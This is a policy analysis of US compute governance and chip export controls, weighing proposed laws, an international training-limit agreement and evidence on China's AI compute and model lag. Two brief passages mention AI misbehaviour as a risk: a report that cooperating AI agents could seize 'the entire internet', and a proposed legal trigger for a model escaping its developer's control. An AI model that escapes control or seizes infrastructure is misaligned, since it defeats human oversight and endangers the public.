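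Capability tests, which ITIF prefers, measure the danger more directly but happen only after training, when a thief may already have copied the model or the developer may already be using it internally. Barnett also warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. *Beyond Training* therefore keeps compute thresholds as a first screen during training and looks for other rules for what happens afterward.

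**Coverage by company size** avoids much of the erosion. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Universities and small startups would be exempt no matter how efficient training became. A new laboratory with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million would also be exempt, though it could be just as dangerous as Anthropic. The framework also still needs a definition of a "very large" model.

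These methods suit different duties. A regulator can set a low compute threshold for notices because they cost little. Expensive audits make more sense for large companies, and an order to stop should depend on the model's test results.

### Using the regime to slow development

Calls to slow AI development grew in 2026. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that he fears AI agents working together could seize "the entire internet" within a year, possibly six months. His essay proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments.

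A company that slows down has to trust that its rivals are doing the same, because it can't see their training runs. A compute regime would help the government check. If six developers agreed to keep every run below 10^27 FLOP for a year, BIS could compare their reports with the register of clusters and the cloud companies' bills. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, because training methods would keep improving. At a factor of 3 a year, a run after 12 months would match one three times its size at the start. The companies would also need legal protection, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law.

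The obvious objection is that China would catch up. Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so his plan depends on an international agreement. Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

Another objection is that the power to pause a company's work is easy to abuse. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it restricted the company's models. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not check.

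Surveillance is a minor worry if the regime covers 15 companies with enormous clusters, but a serious one if it has to cover everyone with 27 H100s. So how quickly thresholds become outdated matters for civil liberties as well as for safety.

### An international agreement verified through chips

Barnett's plan builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Participating countries would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would track new chips from the factory to make sure only those data centers received them. Monitoring hardware, perhaps with inspectors and cameras, would confirm that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, inspectors from a rival country could check that the chips were switched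 off, but then they couldn't run existing models either.

The plan focuses on training because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Ordinary training leaves many copies of them on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other to inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The comparison supports his case for inspections but not for the limit itself. A limit of 10^26 FLOP allows more capable models every year, whereas a limit of 6,000 warheads is just as strict ten years later. Developers might also learn to split one training run across many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring.

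Barnett therefore thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on AI research too. Inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. The limits on research are the weakest part of the plan. Governments can count chips, but researchers can develop better algorithms without a factory, and a country that hides its military data centers could hide a research group as well. American researchers would also have a strong free-speech case against a law that stopped them from publishing.

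Without research limits, a treaty might gain a few years under the slow estimate of algorithmic progress, but only months under the fast one. A few years could help a great deal if safety researchers used them well. In either case, the United States would have to start domestically, because it can't declare its clusters to China if no American agency has a list of them.

### Which powers need a new law

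| Power | Existing legal basis | New statute needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand reports on clusters and training runs | Defense Production Act | Not strictly, but it would be safer |
| Make cloud companies identify foreign customers | Emergency powers | Probably not |
| Make cloud companies identify American customers | None clear | Yes |
| Require security standards and tests | None clear for purely domestic work | Yes |
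| License or pause a training run | None clear | Yes |
| Block a finished model | Export law, on a disputed reading | Yes, for a dependable power |
| Admit foreign inspectors to private data centers | None clear | Yes, besides the agreement itself |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* records that the 2023 order justified its checks on cloud customers by citing a national emergency over cyberattacks, and that the checks applied to foreign users of American services. That reasoning doesn't extend to American developers. Reporting under the Defense Production Act is weak for a different reason, since a new president can end it on the first day in office, as Trump did.

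Several bills would let the government stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under Anthropic's narrower draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to act. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, and that danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a judge is a sensible response to the June order. The high threshold is harder to defend, because evidence strong enough to meet it may arrive too late.

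The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. If Congress replaces California's law with a weak one, developers could have fewer duties than they do now. Democrats will control the new Congress but not the White House, so Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

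Crowell & Moring lists incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments as duties under the FRONTIER Act, but not a register of clusters or advance notice of training runs. The secretary can hardly suspend a dangerous training run if nobody has told the department about it. Congress could fix this by adding the quarterly notice that BIS drafted in 2024.

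## Whether the controls have worked

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, Huawei makes a small fraction of what Nvidia makes, and the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. These facts don't show that chip controls caused the gap, because nobody can observe what would have happened since 2022 without the controls. Greater American investment is an obvious alternative explanation. The Next Web (2026), summarizing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that private AI investment in the United States is 23 times China's.

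Whether the controls have worked also depends on their aim. A six-month lag is a partial success for officials who want to delay China. It does much less for people who worry about dangerous models in general, because most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. For anyone who wants the world to run on American technology, Nvidia's lost sales in China count against the controls, even if the lag is real.

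### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total, a smaller share than in earlier years and less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned.

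Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Thailand. Estimates of all the computing power Chinese developers can use are much rougher. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts made separate estimates and compared them only at the end. One added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The other estimated how much computing power China's chatbots, business software, surveillance and model training require, and got 2.8 million.

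The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The second analyst arrived at a minimum of about 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The analyst considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. An exaflop is a quintillion operations a second, so that total equals about 2.6 million H100s at 16-bit speed, or half as many if the official was counting 8-bit operations. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its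 own data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little information is public.

China is far behind on any of these estimates, but its compute is growing quickly. The official figure rose 146 percent in a year, and IFP expects China's total to nearly double to 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027. The controls have therefore at most reduced how much compute China has added.

Spending gives a very rough idea of how much less. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for four large Chinese ones. IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 times. If compute were proportional to spending, that advantage would be about half as large. The controls could account for some of the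 difference, because they leave Chinese companies with worse chips for their money. But one year's spending is a poor guide to chips bought over several years, and Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is wider because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce a little under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent if Huawei's output is at the high end of Epoch AI's range and Nvidia's is at the low end.

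The lower estimate that Feith gave the Senate, 1 to 2 percent of American output, comes from IFP, which measures output in Nvidia B300s. One B300 is equivalent to about 3.4 H100s, so IFP's figure for American production converts to 23.5 million H100 equivalents, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. IFP's figure for Huawei converts to between 210,000 and 550,000, which differs from Epoch AI's.

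Memory is what limits Huawei most. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that Huawei would run out of the processor dies it had obtained from TSMC within nine months, but that China's largest foundry, SMIC, would be making enough by the end of the year to replace them. High-bandwidth memory has been harder to replace. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the memory each chip uses:

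| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Samsung memory stockpiled by the end of 2024, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, even though Chinese memory production is growing fast. In 2028, Nvidia will still have about 11 times as much usable memory, and its chips will deliver about 9 times as much computing per gigabyte:

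11 × 9 = 99

This forecast could be wrong if Chinese memory makers improve faster than Epoch AI expects, but they are still far behind. CXMT, the largest, has started making a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

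Huawei's chips are also weaker individually. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 performs 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for much of the work of running a trained model. Controls on chips therefore hurt Chinese developers more when they train models than when they serve them to users.

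Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together, which takes more electricity. Its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power for computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, about 70 percent more than H100s would need. China can supply the electricity, but the site has only 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

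### How far behind Chinese models are

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

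The Stanford index makes the gap look smaller. It uses Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464. On this kind of scale, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The difference in scores is less than 3 percent, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Many users also ask easy questions that both models answer well, so the ratings are little guide to how the models would do on a hard research or hacking task.

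Another common measure compares open models with the best models of any kind. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind. This gap can differ from the one between China and the United States, though people often equate them because many of the best open models are Chinese. An American company could close the open gap by publishing the weights of its best model, which would bring China no closer, and the national gap could be smaller than the open one if a Chinese company kept its best model private. American developers also use some models internally or restrict them to selected customers before a public release, so public tests may understate how far ahead they are.

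Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, partly explains why 16 times as much compute gives a lead of only six and a half months. CNAS (2026) points out that distillation doesn't require stealing any weights and frees the developer's own chips for other work. Heffernan reports that IFP used Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of it. If IFP attributed to distillation whatever compute didn't explain, that half could also include the effects of better Chinese algorithms or uncounted rented chips.

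### DeepSeek and doing more with less

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is the best-known evidence that the controls have not worked. The company released a model that rivaled the best American ones and said it had trained it for $6 million, while American developers were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day as investors reacted.

However, DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the original 2022 rule. Its model is good evidence that the rule's threshold was badly chosen, but weaker evidence about controls that do keep good chips out of China.

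A few months later, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND who had worked on the case for governing compute, argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company with few chips can still put most of them into one excellent model, but it then has fewer left for experiments, other models and customers. On this view, China's best model is a poor measure of the controls because their effect is smallest there.

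The choices Chinese companies make support him. Chinese customers reserved much of the capacity in new Malaysian, Indonesian and Thai data centers on contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The developers would have had to rent or smuggle those chips. Companies with enough good chips at home would have had little reason to rent capacity abroad or smuggle chips in.

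Chinese companies have also responded to export restrictions with innovations of their own, according to the *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

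If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips are already good enough for large training runs. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers judged Huawei's older Ascend 910C to be 60 percent as good as an H100. At that rate, 50,000 chips would do the work of 30,000 H100s and could reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. Weaker software would probably slow the run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

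### What the controls cost

Nvidia's share of China's AI chip sales fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, and the investment bank Bernstein expected it to fall to 8 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But the research firm IDC put the share at 34 percent in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC didn't specify which chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones, so its figure and Bernstein's may not measure the same thing.

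The controls cost Nvidia revenue but did not stop its growth. Jensen Huang says Washington made Nvidia give up a $50 billion market, but that is the size of the whole market, and Nvidia would not have won all of it. In the quarter when its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, Nvidia still sold about $650 million of the chips outside China, and its data center computing revenue was up 50 percent from a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

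The Congressional Research Service describes how the Chinese government has retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, and by using antitrust reviews to block American chip deals. The retaliation worked at least once. In July 2025, BIS dropped a license requirement for chip design software in exchange for China's agreement to resume licensing magnet exports to American companies.

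The controls have also hurt some allies and benefited others. The diffusion framework offended the European governments it left out of the top tier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* praised the rule's technical design but warned of "collateral damage on allies and partners." Dutch and Japanese toolmakers still sell large numbers of machines to China, and Feith complains that they undercut American suppliers. A control that only American companies follow costs them sales without keeping the machines out of China.

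According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), the Chinese government is paying for AI funds, laboratories and a national computing network, but allocates chips to companies inefficiently. Chinese developers with too little compute have to choose between improving their next model and preparing for a future without American chips.

### Did the controls buy a lead or speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Feith considers the controls a success. He points out that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek complain about chip shortages, and that people go to great lengths to smuggle chips. Critics think Washington has given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. After the November rule, the economist Haishi Li told NPR, "Now, you know, Chinese chipmakers have the whole Chinese market" (Pak, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor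 chips*).

Both can be right, because the ban on selling the best American chips sends Chinese buyers to Huawei, while the bans on selling lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. The Institute for Progress relies on this distinction when it argues that chip sales to China would not hold Huawei back, since Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. If that is correct, the strongest evidence for the controls comes from those on machines and memory, and it has little bearing on whether the United States should sell finished chips like the H200.

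Huawei's rising shipments partly support the self-reliance argument. IDC found that the company shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But the gap in computing power is still very large, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in chip quality until at least 2030. China may become self-reliant, in that it buys mostly Chinese chips, and still fall further behind.

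The timing also complicates the argument that American controls drove China to its own chips. China adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030, eight years before the AI chip controls. The biggest shift in its market came when Washington was loosening those controls. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's advanced AI chips in 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025. In December 2025 it had forecast about half for 2026. The following month BIS made H200 sales to China possible, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. A critic could plausibly reply that Beijing did so because it had learned from earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers, but if so, relaxing the controls now would not undo the effect.

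A stronger objection is that the controls have never had a fair test. Heim lists several failures. Nvidia redesigned its chips. TSMC made Huawei about 3 million dies, enough for chips equal to roughly a million H100s. News of the December 2024 memory controls leaked that July, so Chinese companies had months to stockpile. Hindustan Times cites an IFP estimate that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China had obtained neither, and bought nothing in their place, the American advantage would be almost twice as large.

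This objection weakens both readings. Because the controls leaked so badly, supporters can't claim their full benefit, and critics can't cite China's good models as proof that stricter controls would fail. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the chip controls with the West's Cold War export controls, which delayed the other side's access to technology but didn't prevent it. The evidence on AI chips also supports a claim of delay at most.

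### Can anyone estimate the effect?

ChinaTalk has tried to estimate the delay from just the November 2026 rule on remote access. It modeled China's compute with and without the rule, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips because frontier training needs large clusters. The delay is how much later China reaches a given level of compute with the rule than without it, so reaching that level in June instead of March would be a delay of three months.

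In the model, each 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays China by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require BIS to stop somewhat more than half of that compute. How much BIS will stop depends on the rule's scope, how many licenses BIS grants and how many customers evade the rule. Uncertainty about how much it will stop explains about half the spread in the results.

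This forecasts an effect rather than measuring one, and its precision doesn't show that BIS has enforced the rule. It also covers only compute. ChinaTalk itself expects a narrower gap in model capability, because Chinese developers can distill American models or use stolen weights.

The rule offers a chance to measure how much rented compute matters. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, whereas smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have far fewer alternatives to renting. If rented compute matters as much as ChinaTalk argues, the smaller companies should fall further behind the large ones after the February 2027 deadline. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups' test scores and release dates over the same months. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as better algorithms, would not bias the comparison,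 but trouble raising money could, because it mostly affects the smaller companies.

### What the next two years could show

The first reports since November are consistent with the rule hurting Chinese AI companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has reportedly postponed releases, and Bloomberg found spare capacity in Asian data centers. But executives have a reason to blame Washington for a slow year, and data centers that lose a Chinese tenant may find another.

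American developers also tightened their defenses against distillation in the same months. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months if both pressures continue. If it does, nobody could tell from the gap alone which of the two caused it.

One prediction already has a date. In June 2026, Elon Musk said a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and the head of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long". A match in the first three months of the year would put China seven to nine months behind. Other results would help to separate the two readings:

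| What to watch | If the controls are extending the lead | If they are speeding up self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's computing output in 2028 | About 1 percent of Nvidia's, using Chinese memory | More than 10 percent, using Chinese memory |
| CXMT's high-bandwidth memory | Most of it remains unusable | Most of it works, in large quantities |
| Gap between the best models | Nine months or more, and growing | Six months or less, with Chinese models trained on Chinese chips |
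| Chinese chips abroad | Few exports, because Huawei can't meet demand at home | Large Huawei clusters in countries that once bought from Nvidia |

The first two rows are the most informative, because distillation can't improve memory production. The year 2027 should also be a better test than the previous four, because Huawei will have used up its foreign memory, if Epoch AI is right, and renting will be getting harder. Some large stockpiles will remain, though, including the H200s in Hong Kong that Beijing could let into the mainland.

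The number of licenses BIS grants will be an earlier sign of whether the remote access rule works than any test score. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year. If BIS approves most of them, or accepts that large data centers serve only recommender systems, China will keep its rented chips and the rule will have no effect. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The rule's effect could depend largely on how BIS treats that one customer.
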